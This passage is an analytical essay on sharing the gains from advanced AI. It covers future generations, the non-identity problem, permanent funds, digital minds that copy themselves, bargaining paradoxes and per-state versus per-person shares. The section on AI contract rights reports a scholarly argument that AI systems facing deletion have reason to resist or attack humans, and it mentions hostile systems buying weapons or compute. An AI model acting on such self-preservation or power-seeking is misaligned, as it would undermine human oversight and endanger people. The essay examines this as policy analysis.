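Treating humanity as a single party matters less when people's interests coincide. Nearly everyone would want a trustee to stop directors from stealing the foundation's money, or to halt the release of a model that could help someone start a pandemic. But people disagree about how to spend the money. If the foundation pays for cancer research, a nurse in Kenya might prefer clean water in her district, but her consent isn't required because she isn't a separate party. The trustee has to choose between her and the cancer patients, and can truthfully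 claim to serve humanity either way.

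## Future generations and AI systems as claimants

A trustee for humanity could ask living people how they want the money spent, but not people who will be born in 2100, even though they would live under any settlement that lasted that long. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, after 64 years the people born since a settlement began would outnumber the 8.3 billion who were alive at its start.

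### The case for counting future people

*Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* (Cormack 2019) starts from the claim that principles for sharing should be justifiable to everyone who will be subject to them, including future generations. A settlement over AI gains could bind people for a very long time. If it promised the owners of AI companies that no government would ever impose a special tax on them, a voter in 2100 would inherit that promise without having agreed to it. A settlement can also exclude later people by setting a cutoff date, as happened to Alaska Native people born after 1971.

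Future people cannot respond in kind to what present people do to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes this imbalance as permanent, whereas power among people who live at the same time can shift. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the result the "tyranny of the contemporary", in which each generation takes modest benefits for itself and leaves much larger burdens to later ones.

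Future people will have rights when they exist, and people alive now can already do things that will violate those rights. This is true even if, as some philosophers object, people who don't exist can't have rights. An engineer who knowingly builds a bridge that will collapse in 120 years wrongs the drivers who will be on it, even though none of them has been born.

Whether future people can have a right to the gains from advanced AI depends on what a right is. Under the interest theory, a right protects something that matters to its holder, so a future person can have one. Under the will theory, the holder must be able to demand or waive what the right guarantees, which rules out people who don't yet exist. The interest theory therefore supports future people's claim to benefit from a settlement. It gives weaker support to their claim to a say in its terms, because someone else would have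 to exercise that claim for them.

Distance in time is a poor reason to give future people's welfare less weight. If welfare lost 5 per cent of its weight each year, one person's happiness today would count as much as that of about 170 equally happy people a century from now. Rawls and the economist Frank Ramsey both rejected this kind of discounting. Discounting money is different, because money invested today can grow.

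### Bargaining without a threat

Some theories of justice leave out future people. David Gauthier argued in 1986 that moral rules are limits that self-interested people would accept because everyone gains from cooperating. On such a "mutual advantage" theory, a person has a place in the agreement because others gain from their cooperation or would suffer if they withheld it. People born in 2100 are left out because they can neither help nor harm the people of 2026.

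Allen Buchanan criticised the broader idea of justice as reciprocity, which limits justice to people who contribute. *The Limits of Reciprocity* (Schmidtz 2012) quotes his objection that this idea cannot assess "the choice of criteria for membership in the class of contributors". A worker in a wheelchair contributes nothing in an office that has only stairs, but only because of how someone designed the building. People alive today are designing the economy that people in 2100 will enter. If AI does all the paid work in that economy, a rule that rewards only contributors would exclude the people of 2100 because of a condition that earlier people created.

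Gauthier replied that generations overlap. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius 1999) illustrates this with a family. A woman will need her nephew's care in old age, and he will provide it only if he has £10,000. She therefore won't spend her own money caring for her father unless her father sets aside £10,000 for the nephew. If other care would cost the father more than £10,000, he is better off setting the money aside, even if he dies before the nephew is born.

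The philosopher Joseph Heath turned this reply into a game, which Arrhenius simplifies. People live for 80 years, so four generations are alive in each 20-year period. They can cooperate to grow corn. If *x* people cooperate, each of them gets 2*x*, and anyone who shares the crop without working gets 2*x* + 3. If nobody cooperates, everyone gets 3.

The oldest person always stops working, because nobody can punish them later. The other three cooperate as long as everyone their age or younger has done so. Someone who cooperates gets 6 in each of three working periods and 9 in old age, for a total of 27. Someone who shirked in youth would get 7 once and then 3 in each remaining period as cooperation collapsed, for a total of only 16.

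Now suppose a fertiliser would increase the first period's crop but ruin the soil for ever from the fifth period on. Nobody in the fourth period would have a reason to cooperate, since there would be no later crop to protect. People in the third period would foresee this and not cooperate either, and so on back to the first. If the first generation used the fertiliser, its own cooperation would therefore break down. Heath concluded that every generation has an effective threat against all earlier ones.

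Arrhenius shows that the threat does not prevent less drastic damage. If the soil is useless in the fifth period but recovers in the sixth, the two youngest people in the fourth period still do better by cooperating, because they will live to see the recovery. The people of the first period gain 12 between them from the fertiliser, while those of the fourth and fifth periods lose 20. The first generation could also reduce all later harvests until cooperation yielded only slightly more than 3. Later people would still cooperate, since a tiny gain is better than none.

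In a settlement over AI gains, the living could likewise keep nearly everything and leave their successors just enough to make revolt pointless. The overlap between generations protects people who will soon be adults, because today's workers will depend on them for care and taxes. That protection could weaken if machines provide the care and generate the tax revenue.

A defender of future people's claims can drop the idea that justice depends on exchange. In *Justice and Future Generations*, the philosopher Donald Hubin starts by assuming that we owe future people nothing directly, then looks for duties of justice that still concern them. For example, a father who has exchanged promises with his contemporaries to preserve a fund for their grandchildren might owe it to those contemporaries to help. The parties would be the people who made the promise, with the grandchildren as recipients.

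### The non-identity problem

Even a settlement that tried to count future people's losses would have trouble measuring those losses, because most of those people would not exist at the baseline. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous as the non-identity problem.

Who someone is depends on which egg and sperm they came from, so a small change in when their parents conceived would have produced a different child. Large policies change when people meet, move and have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the European Union's student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births.

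Suppose a country can either spend its AI windfall now or save half of it. If it spends everything, a woman called Amina will be living on $20,000 a year in 2150, and her life will be hard but worth living. If it saves, many small changes will follow, so that Amina is never born and a man called Bruno lives on $40,000 a year instead.

Amina can't complain that the country made her worse off by spending, because she would not have existed if it had saved. Nor can Bruno, who never exists if the country spends. If the same is true of everyone else in 2150, and the people alive today gain, spending the whole windfall is a Pareto improvement over saving. Parfit used a similar case, in which a community uses up its natural resources. He thought the lower quality of life must count against that choice, even though the choice is worse for nobody in particular.

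The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out several replies, including David Boonin's, which is to accept the conclusion that such choices are not wrong. He thinks people condemn them because a low quality of life is normally a sign that someone has been made worse off, and they forget that in these cases it isn't. But many philosophers have kept this in mind for decades and still think such choices are wrong.

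Another reply is to compare how well people live in each future, whoever they are. Bruno's life is better than Amina's, so the country should save. But it is hard to compare populations of different sizes this way. If we judge by total welfare, a population of 101 billion people with a welfare of 1 each is better than a population of 1 billion with a welfare of 100 each. Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion". Judging by average welfare avoids it, but then it would be wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else were happier still.

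A third group of philosophers redefines harm. On their "threshold" view, an act harms a person if it leaves them below a level that everyone is entitled to, even if they would not have existed without it. If a decent life in 2150 costs $25,000 a year, Amina has a complaint. If she had $30,000, she would not, even though Bruno could have had $40,000.

The threshold view seems the most useful for a settlement, because it gives future people a baseline that does not depend on who they are. Living people, including children, could still compare their position with what they would otherwise have had. However, the view does little for people above the threshold. It could forbid a settlement that left people in 2150 poor, but might allow one that left them comfortable while a few families owned nearly everything.

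### An unknown number of shares

Dividing a fund equally requires knowing how many people will share it. A fund of $10 trillion divided among the 8.3 billion people now alive comes to about $1,200 each. If it also had to cover 13 billion people born over the next century, each share would fall to $470. With 100 billion future people, each share would be $92, and if humanity never died out, it would be zero.

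The settlement may affect how many people are born. A payment for each child could encourage parents to have more children, while a long and pleasant retirement might lead them to have fewer. Nobody can therefore work out the future population before setting the shares.

A fund can make future people recipients without counting them in advance by adopting a rule for each year's payments instead of a share for each person. It might pay out only what it earns, or first make sure that everyone alive that year has enough to live on.

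These rules still have to weigh future people against today's poor. If AI makes the economy fifty times larger, a typical person in 2150 may be far richer than almost anyone is now. Taking money from someone who now lives on $3 a day to make people in 2150 even richer would be perverse. Future people would then have a better claim to protection against irreversible losses, or to a chance to revise the terms, than to an equal payment.

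### Rawls and Gardiner on a contract across generations

Rawls tried to include later generations in his original position, where representatives choose principles without knowing whom they represent. His representatives all belong to the same generation but don't know which one. He did not assemble representatives of every generation because people who live at different times cannot cooperate, and he thought questions of justice arose only where cooperation was possible.

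The representatives' ignorance alone gives them no reason to save, because whatever they decide, earlier generations have already saved for them or failed to. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls added the assumption that the representatives care about their descendants, as if each were the head of a family line. That gives them a reason to save, but it builds the desired answer into their motives. Even then, heads of families might save for their grandchildren but care little about anyone born three centuries later.

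Rawls withdrew the assumption in *Political Liberalism* (1993). The representatives must instead choose a rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Because they don't know whether they belong to the generation of 1926 or 2126, they would reject both a rule that let earlier generations spend everything and one that left the first generations in misery so that later ones could be rich.

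On this approach, each generation has to save until it can establish just institutions that will last. After that, it must maintain them and leave its successors at least the equivalent of what it received. If the AI windfall is new wealth that nobody inherited, people in a country with secure institutions might be free to spend most of it. They would be less free to spend it if it came largely from inherited knowledge, or if so much private wealth would undermine the institutions.

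Gardiner doubts that either Rawls or Gauthier has solved the problem. In *A Contract on Future Generations?*, he argues that cooperation in the usual sense does not apply between generations, and that the conflict between them is worse than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, each prisoner does better by betraying the other, but both would gain from a binding agreement to stay silent. By contrast, the first generation would give something up under an agreement to save and get nothing in return. Gardiner thinks contract theory needs either rethinking or a new version made for generations.

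Makoff and Read, in *Beyond Just Justice*, would give up the metaphor of a contract because earlier people create later ones and control the conditions in which those later people live. They prefer to think of future generations as "who we will become" rather than as a separate group. This may better describe how a family cares for its grandchildren. It is less helpful when a shareholder wants dividends now from money that would otherwise go to a fund for 2150, because someone still has to argue for the fund.

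### Commissioners for the unborn

A few governments have appointed people to argue for future generations. In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A Future Generations Commissioner and the Auditor General oversee these bodies (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). The commissioner publishes advice every five years, a year before an election, according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

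The commissioner can recommend changes but cannot veto a budget. Derek Walker, whom the Welsh government appointed to the post in 2022, told the BBC that he was "frustrated at progress". In March 2026 a committee of the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, found that public bodies were still putting short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking. Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) adds that the Act lacks the power to hold those bodies to account. Eight days later, Hutt (2026), the minister responsible, said the Act "underpins everything we do in Welsh Government".

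Israel gave its representative of future generations more power. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations. The commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from ministries and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice could delay it. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor. It later abolished the commission, and the future generations he had represented could not vote against the members responsible.

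The United Nations General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (Walker, 2025) credits the Welsh Act with helping to bring about the declaration. Governments promised in the declaration to consider future people's interests, but it is not legally binding and gives nobody the power to veto a decision on their behalf.

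In a settlement over AI gains, a representative for future people would need at least the power to delay a change and a term that the current government could not cut short. Courts already appoint representatives for future claimants in some injury cases. A representative for people in 2150 would have a harder job, though, because those people's wishes are unknown and may conflict.

### Funds that spend only their return

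A permanent fund can provide for future generations without anyone having to guess what they will want. Norway aims, over time, to spend only the expected return on its oil fund after inflation, which it currently estimates at 3 per cent a year. Alaska's constitution forbids legislators to spend the principal of the state's oil fund, but does not require them to offset inflation.

Small differences in spending have large effects over a century. The table starts with a fund of $7 trillion, the estimated size of the one in the Sanders bill, and uses an assumed return of 4 per cent a year after inflation. All amounts are in today's prices.

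| Paid out each year | Fund after 50 years | Fund after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $11.5 trillion | $18.9 trillion |
| 4% | $7 trillion | $7 trillion |
| 5% | $4.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Sanders bill would pay out 5 per cent of its fund each year. If the fund earned a real return of 4 per cent, it would shrink by 1 per cent a year and keep about 37 per cent of its value after a century (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Annual payments would fall from $350 billion to about $128 billion. A legislator facing an election might hardly notice the first year's loss of $70 billion, especially if share prices were rising.

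Spending only the real return preserves the fund's total value, but the amount per person still falls if the population grows. If the fund stayed at $7 trillion and the population grew by 1 per cent a year, the amount per person would fall to about 37 per cent of its starting level after a century. To prevent this, the fund would have to reinvest part of its real return.

Legislators can also change the spending rule. A constitutional limit makes this harder, but it could stop people in 2100 from using the money in an emergency nobody foresaw. Future people would probably be safer with a fund they could control once they were adults than with one their ancestors had locked permanently.

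### AI systems that can be copied

Some AI systems may be able to bargain before anyone knows whether they have interests. This is almost the opposite of the problem with future people, who will have interests but can't bargain with anyone alive today. A strict mutual-advantage theory could therefore count a powerful AI system as a party to the settlement even if it feels nothing, while excluding everyone born after 2100.

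In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machines that could have conscious experiences and desires. If the welfare of these machines mattered for its own sake, they might have a claim to benefit. They could also get far more welfare than a human from the same resources, because they might be cheaper to run, think much faster or feel more intense pleasure.

Equal shares don't work if digital minds can claim them, because software is easy to copy. Suppose a country pays each of its one million residents an equal share of $10 billion a year, or $10,000. It then admits one digital mind, which copies itself so that the number of copies doubles every day. After 20 days there are more than a million copies, and each resident's payment has fallen to about $4,900. The copies also have a majority if everyone has a vote. After 30 days there are more than a billion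 copies, and each payment is about $9. A shortage of computer chips would slow this down, but the copies could use their payments to buy more chips.

Paying according to need would not protect the human residents. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. A fund designed to do the most good with each dollar would then favour the digital minds.

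Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying that people might also accept for themselves. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes, governments would probably ration births or require parents to set aside money for each child. A mind that copied itself might likewise have to divide its vote among the copies. In the example above, all the copies together would have one vote and one payment, however many there were.

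One proposed compromise would give digital minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. This would be almost ideal for someone who wanted to maximise total welfare. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, provided that digital minds had made the world astronomically rich. The main difficulty would be ensuring that digital minds kept to the agreement once they no longer needed humans.

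One way to make a settlement hold would be to build digital minds that want to honour it. But a company that can design a mind's preferences can also design it to consent, so its consent would be weak evidence that the terms were fair to it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether designing minds this way would be objectionable even if the minds were sincerely content, just as many people would object to parents who engineered an obedient child.

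### Contract and property rights for AI systems

The legal case for AI rights need not depend on consciousness, since companies can already make contracts, own property and sue without having feelings. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AGI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their property, on the grounds that this would make humans safer.

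Under current law, an AI system belongs to its developer, which may delete the system if its goals differ from the company's. A capable system would therefore have a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with invented numbers. If humans and AI systems attack each other, each side gets 1,000. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

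A contract not to attack would be useless, since a victorious attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Contracts for ordinary trade might work better. An AI system could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal against either side. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would. Each side then gains more from peace than from war, as long as both expect to keep trading.

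The result depends on how much each side values later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting those gains would generally just mean more trades were needed, but in their own example this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and an attack still looks better. They also acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome if each side expects it from the other.

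Humans must also continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that even an AI system that was better than people at every task might hire them to maintain its servers, so that it could use its scarce chips for more valuable work. This argument fails if energy is the scarce resource, because people need energy too. It also fails if an AI system becomes so powerful that it could seize everything while losing almost nothing.

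The proposal leaves open whether AI systems should vote, and it rejects a right to reproduce because unlimited copying could destroy the balance that makes trade attractive. An AI system would be a party to its own contracts, but not necessarily to the settlement. It would resemble a foreign company, which can own a factory but has no vote on the taxes it pays.

### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can object that a claim to benefit requires someone who can benefit, and nobody has shown that an AI system can. A program can output a request for money without anything being good or bad for it. Salib and Goldstein themselves stress how hard it is to determine whether AI systems will have welfare or what it would consist of. This doubt doesn't apply to future humans, who will need food and shelter much as people do now.

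*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, objects to the argument from numbers on the grounds that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish one being with an unusually strong claim from a large group of beings with ordinary claims. A billion copies may together need more than one person, but no single copy has a stronger claim than that person. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but an equal payment to each claimant would still shrink as the copies multiplied.

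If each AI system had a share, a company could increase its influence by building more systems and training them to want what the company wanted. Property rights could also give a hostile system the money to buy weapons or computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make the rights conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to become more dangerous. That would work only if someone detected violations in time.

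The philosopher Nicholas Agar suggests avoiding the conflict by not creating beings whose claims could overwhelm those of humans, an option available only before such beings exist. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have often used supposed differences in status to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals, so a permanent ban on AI claimants could be a serious injustice. For now, uncertainty about AI welfare is a better reason to investigate it and restrict copying than to give every system a share.

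## How the list of parties changes the baseline and the shares

Whether advanced AI leaves everyone better off can depend entirely on who counts as a party. Suppose countries A and B each earn 100 a year. In A, company owners earn 40 and workers earn 60. In B, owners earn 20 and workers earn 80. Then advanced AI arrives, and most of the companies that run it belong to A's owners.

| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
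|---|---|---|---|
| Owners in A | 40 | 200 | +160 |
| Workers in A | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Owners in B | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| Workers in B | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Country A | 100 | 250 | +150 |
| Country B | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Everyone together | 200 | 360 | +160 |

If the parties are the two states, this is a Pareto improvement, because A gains 150 and B gains 10. The same is true if the parties are the owners in each country, or if humanity as a whole is the only party. But if workers are parties too, it is not a Pareto improvement, because workers in both countries lose.

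Moving 20 from owners to workers would make up the workers' losses. A's owners could pay all of it and still be 140 ahead, or the owners in each country could pay 10 to the workers there. Either way, nobody would earn less than before AI. But a settlement would require the payment only if workers counted as parties, because both countries, and the owners in each, gain without it.

A list of states gives B's people some protection. If B's owners had gained only 5, B's total income would have fallen to 95, and its government could have objected. Owners in both countries would still have gained, and so would humanity as a whole, so a list of either would have shown no loss. When a country's total income rises, its winners can always afford to cover its losers' losses without foreign help. Treating states as parties therefore ensures that each country has enough money to compensate its losers,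 though they may not receive it.

Listing workers as a group can also hide losses. Suppose A has 60 workers who each earned 1, and ten of them lose all their income to AI. If A's owners pay the workers 10 and a union divides it equally, each worker gets about 0.17. The group's total income is back at 60, but the ten who lost their jobs are still 83 per cent worse off. The money has to reach those ten only if the workers are listed individually.

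### Compensation that nobody pays

The weaker test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. A change passes Hicks's version if the losers could not pay the winners enough to give it up. The two-country example passes both versions. The owners gain 180 in all and could cover the workers' loss of 20, while the workers would offer at most 20 to stop AI, far less than the owners would lose.

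Kaldor thought economists had no special authority on whether the losers should actually receive compensation, which he considered a political question. The test is useful for comparing many policies, such as where to build roads, because a person who loses from one project may gain from the next. It is much less reassuring if the same people keep losing.

Compensation also costs money to deliver. In B, where owners gain 20 and workers lose 10, the government could fully compensate the workers without leaving the owners worse off than before AI only if taxes and administration wasted no more than half of what it collected. A's owners could bear far more waste, so a country with a small gain has a better excuse for not paying.

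Trade with China gives some idea of how much compensation people receive in practice. Cheaper imports helped American shoppers and many businesses but hurt people who made competing goods. In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues followed the earnings of individual American workers from 1992 to 2007. They compared people who in 1991 worked in industries that would soon face a surge of Chinese imports with people in less exposed industries. Over those 16 years, a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of exposure earned less in total than one at the 25th percentile. The gap was 46 per cent of a year's starting pay, or about $18,400 for someone who started on $40,000.

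The losses fell mainly on people who already earned less. Autor and colleagues found that high-wage workers also changed employers often, but were better able to do so without losing much pay. That may be a poor guide to AI. A well-paid engineer could leave a struggling factory because other companies still wanted her skills, but they might not want them if AI systems had the same skills.

Public payments replaced only a small part of the income that American households lost to competition from Chinese imports. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas across the United States. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, household earnings fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult, while government payments rose by about $58 per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to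 foreign competition, supplied 23 cents of the $58. Most of the increase came from general programmes, such as medical and disability benefits.

These studies compare places and workers with different exposure, so they can't show whether the country as a whole gained. But if it did, the winners could have paid for much more than they did.

Areas exposed to import competition recovered better than the factory workers who lost their jobs there. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that after 2010, growth in other kinds of work more than made up for the factory jobs these areas had lost. Most of the new jobs went to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American job. Former factory workers seldom moved into them, and mostly stayed where they were, grew older and never fully recovered their earnings. *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*,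 a summary from the American economic research organisation NBER, reports that employment began to recover around 2009 and had grown by 2 percentage points by 2019, but mostly declined among US-born Black and white people until the late 2010s.

By 2019, a settlement would have counted as a success if its parties were towns, but if its parties were the workers of 1991, they would still have been owed money.

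### Today, or what would happen without a deal

The two-country example measures gains from today's incomes. If the baseline is instead what would happen without a deal, the result depends on what people expect to happen. Suppose AI would arrive anyway and produce the incomes in the table's second column. Owners would then have 240 without a settlement, so paying 20 to workers would leave the owners worse off than the baseline. Workers would not count as losing, because the baseline already includes their fall to 50 in A and 70 in B.

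Now suppose that without a deal the two countries would sabotage each other's data centres. A's owners would get 120 and its workers 40, while B's owners would get 15 and its workers 60. A settlement that only kept the peace would produce the incomes in the table, and every group would gain from it. Workers would still earn 20 less than they do today.

A cautious settlement might try to ensure that nobody fell below today's income or below what they would have had without a deal. If AI would arrive peacefully anyway, owners would need 240 and workers 140, for a total of 380, but the two countries would have only 360. Someone would have to choose between the baselines unless the settlement itself created at least another 20, for instance by opening B's market to A's products.

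Owners who expect to gain without a deal will prefer the no-deal baseline, while workers who expect to lose without one will prefer a baseline of today's incomes. Today's incomes are easier to check because tax records exist, whereas nobody can observe what would happen without a deal. The no-deal baseline also favors a party that can threaten to do damage. People not yet born have neither baseline, because which people are born depends on the settlement itself (the non-identity problem).

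### Splitting a dollar

The baseline sets the least each party must receive, but it doesn't determine how to divide the rest. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over the baseline.

Suppose three people can share a dollar if they all agree, and get nothing otherwise. The product of their gains is largest when each gets a third. If two of them must act through one negotiator, there are only two bargainers, and the product is largest when each side gets half. The pair splits its 50 cents evenly, so each member gets 25 cents instead of 33. The third person, who has done nothing differently, gets 50 cents instead of 33.

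The economist John Harsanyi described this result in 1977, and it became known as the joint-bargaining paradox because people usually join unions and alliances to become stronger. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, quote an explanation from the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues. Each person who bargains separately has a "right to talk". When two people merge, they trade two of these rights for one, which helps everyone outside the group.

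Chae and Heidhues extended Nash's solution to groups. Every group gets the same bargaining weight, whatever its size, and its members divide that weight equally. Their solution maximises the product of (*xᵢ* − *dᵢ*)^(1/*cᵢ*), where *xᵢ* is what person *i* receives, *dᵢ* is what they would get if the talks failed, and *cᵢ* is the number of people in their group. When the parties split a dollar, each person's share is 1 ÷ (number of groups × size of their own group). Someone in a pair facing one outsider therefore gets 1 ÷ (2 × 2), or a quarter.

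The paradox also arises under other formulas. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, by Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, proves that five other solutions from game theory give the same answer when all the groups have to agree.

The same reasoning applies to the two countries. Suppose the parties are equally strong, they measure gains from today, and nobody can use AI until they all agree. They then have 160 to divide.

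| Parties | Gain for each party | Gain for all workers together |
|---|---|---|
| Country A and country B | 80 | whatever the governments pass on |
| Owners in A, workers in A, owners in B, workers in B | 40 | 80 |
| Owners in A, owners in B, one union of all workers | 53 | 53 |
| One association of all owners, one union of all workers | 80 | 80 |

Workers who formed one union across both countries would reduce their gain from 80 to 53, unless the owners merged as well. The number of people in each group makes no difference, so a union with a hundred times as many members as the two groups of owners would still be one party out of three.

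Real owners would be in a much stronger position than this, because they can use AI without asking the workers. The table therefore isolates the effect of the list of parties and does not predict what anyone would get.

Under the paradox, members of a group have a reason to leave if they can. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study a game in which each member of a group chooses whether to stay or bargain alone. Suppose three people bargain as a group with one outsider over a dollar. The group gets half, or 17 cents per member. If one member leaves, there are three parties, so the leaver gets 33 cents and the two who stayed still get 17 each. Either of those two can then do better by leaving too, so in the end all four people bargain alone and get 25 cents each.

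In this example the group breaks up, though that does not happen in every game. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove more generally that if members switch one at a time, each to get a better payoff, the switching always ends.

Bergantiños and colleagues suggest that the paradox matters less when people can't leave their groups, as when countries negotiate over greenhouse gases. This is true if the worry is that groups will fall apart, but it doesn't make the result fair. If India and Tuvalu each get one share, someone in India can't avoid the loss by leaving the country and negotiating alone.

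### When a group can bargain without losing

The paradox depends on the pair having to behave like one person. Imai and Watanabe (2005) remove this requirement in *On the Neutrality of Coalition Formation in a Pure Bargaining Problem*. Players can sign contracts to share their winnings before they negotiate over the dollar, but each can still make and reject offers individually. Imai and Watanabe found that all the players join one coalition, but each gets on average what they would have got alone.

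Their result assumes that every extra cent is worth the same to a player. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives a later example in which two of three players value each extra cent less than the one before, which makes them more willing to settle for a small sum. Bargaining alone, these two get 25 cents each and the third gets 50. If one negotiator who values money the same way represents both, the pair gets only 33 cents in total.

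A well-designed contract can reverse this. Suppose the partners agree to pay one of them in proportion to the square of what the pair wins. If the pair's winnings fall by half, his pay falls by three quarters, so he has good reason to hold out. The pair then gets 67 cents. If the contract pays him 0.6 times the square of the winnings, he gets about 27 cents and his partner gets 40, so both gain. With Imai's numbers, he would get only 11 cents, less than the 25 he had alone.

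Another solution is to put larger groups' proposals to a vote more often. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) models bargaining in which the members of each group first agree on a proposal, and then a random draw decides which group's proposal everyone votes on. If every group has the same chance, a pair's proposal is drawn only as often as a single player's. If a group's chance is proportional to its size, the pair's proposal is drawn two thirds of the time, and each member again gets a third of the dollar. Vidal-Puga later showed that this rule removes the paradox in all convex games, in which a player contributes more the larger the group they join.

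Merging can also help a group that could do something useful without the outsider. In Vidal-Puga's example, two players can each produce 1 alone, the third can produce 2.69 alone, and all three together can produce 5.19. If the two can produce 2.5 as a pair, merging raises each one's payoff from 1.22 to 1.25, even though the merged pair has only a single right to talk. If they can produce only 2 as a pair, no more than they produce separately, merging lowers each one's payoff from 1.135 to 1.125. Countries that could run a rival AI project together would therefore have more reason to negotiate as a bloc than countries that can offer only their agreement to the settlement.

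A veto inside the group can be valuable when the outsider doesn't know how much the members want a deal. In *Hanging Together or Hanged Separately*, Konrad and Cusack (2014) imagine a seller with one item for each of two buyers. Each buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only that buyer knows it. If the buyers decide separately, the seller does best by asking each for 0.5, and each buyer gains 0.125 on average.

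If the buyers make a pact to accept only when both are satisfied, the seller has to please both and lowers the price to 0.33, which raises each buyer's expected gain to 0.148. But the buyers then turn down some deals that one of them wanted, and the total expected gain, including the seller's, falls by about a fifth. The pact also doesn't help the buyers if they always value the items equally, because the seller then goes back to asking 0.5. Two governments that wanted access to the same AI model for different purposes might get a lower price with such a pact, at the risk of getting no access at all.

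Yoo and Sethi's *Group Bargaining* models two countries dividing a fixed sum by treaty, with winners and losers inside each. A country's population does not affect the total it can expect. A country gets more if it needs a larger majority to ratify the treaty, and its people also share the gain more equally. It gets less if delegates negotiate for it, and the gain is then shared less equally, though a larger delegation reduces the inequality. If this holds for AI, people who let a few officials negotiate for them could get a smaller part of a smaller national share.

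### What people did in the laboratory

*Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* (Berninghaus, Güth and Keser, 1999) tested joint bargaining with 144 students at the University of Karlsruhe, who played for money over 20 rounds. Players X and Y each had 97 points to divide with player Z. If both voted to merge, they bargained with Z over all 194 points and split their winnings equally.

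Y was in a stronger position than X. If the talks failed, Y still got 24 points and X got nothing, or 36 between them if they had merged. Z got 11 from each failed negotiation, or 22 if X and Y had merged. In theory, only X should have wanted to merge.

| Average points per round | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash prediction, bargaining separately | 43 | 55 | 96 |
| Nash prediction, merged | 52 | 52 | 90 |
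| Actual, bargaining separately | 41.0 | 44.5 | 84.6 |
| Actual, merged | 42.1 | 42.1 | 69.8 |

X and Y merged in 40 per cent of cases. X voted to merge 77 per cent of the time, but Y also did so 51 per cent of the time. Merging made no statistically significant difference to what X and Y earned, but it reduced Z's earnings by about 15 points, more than twice the predicted loss.

Part of the reason is that talks with a merged pair failed more often, in 23 per cent of cases compared with 12 per cent. Players who voted to merge also tended to demand more. Berninghaus and colleagues therefore think merging selected tough bargainers, so Z faced more stubborn opponents. *Unity suggests strength*, the version they published in 2003, attributes Z's loss to more frequent conflicts and the merged pair's higher ambitions. In a separate experiment, reported in *Decentralized versus collective bargaining*,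 Berninghaus, Güth and Lechler (2002) likewise found that people responded sensibly to their strategic position, but not as Nash's solution predicts.

The Karlsruhe experiment is only indirect evidence about the paradox. X and Y had separate sums to divide with Z, and merging raised what they would get if the talks failed, so the theory predicted that Z, the outsider, would lose. In Harsanyi's case there is one dollar to divide and merging adds nothing, so the theory predicts that the outsider gains. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a bloc of poor countries would do as badly as the simple formula implies. They also suggest that such a bloc might more often fail to reach a deal.

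### One share per state or one per person

If a settlement paid the 193 members of the United Nations equally, each would get 0.52 per cent of the total. The table divides $1 trillion a year under three rules, assuming populations of 8.3 billion for the world, 1.45 billion for India and 10,000 for Tuvalu. The last rule divides half the money equally among states and half by population, as Forethought proposes for the reserved part of its AGI project.

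| Rule | India | Per person in India | Tuvalu | Per person in Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share per state | $5.2 billion | $3.60 | $5.2 billion | $518,000 |
| One share per person | $175 billion | $120 | $1.2 million | $120 |
| Half and half | $90 billion | $62 | $2.6 billion | $259,000 |

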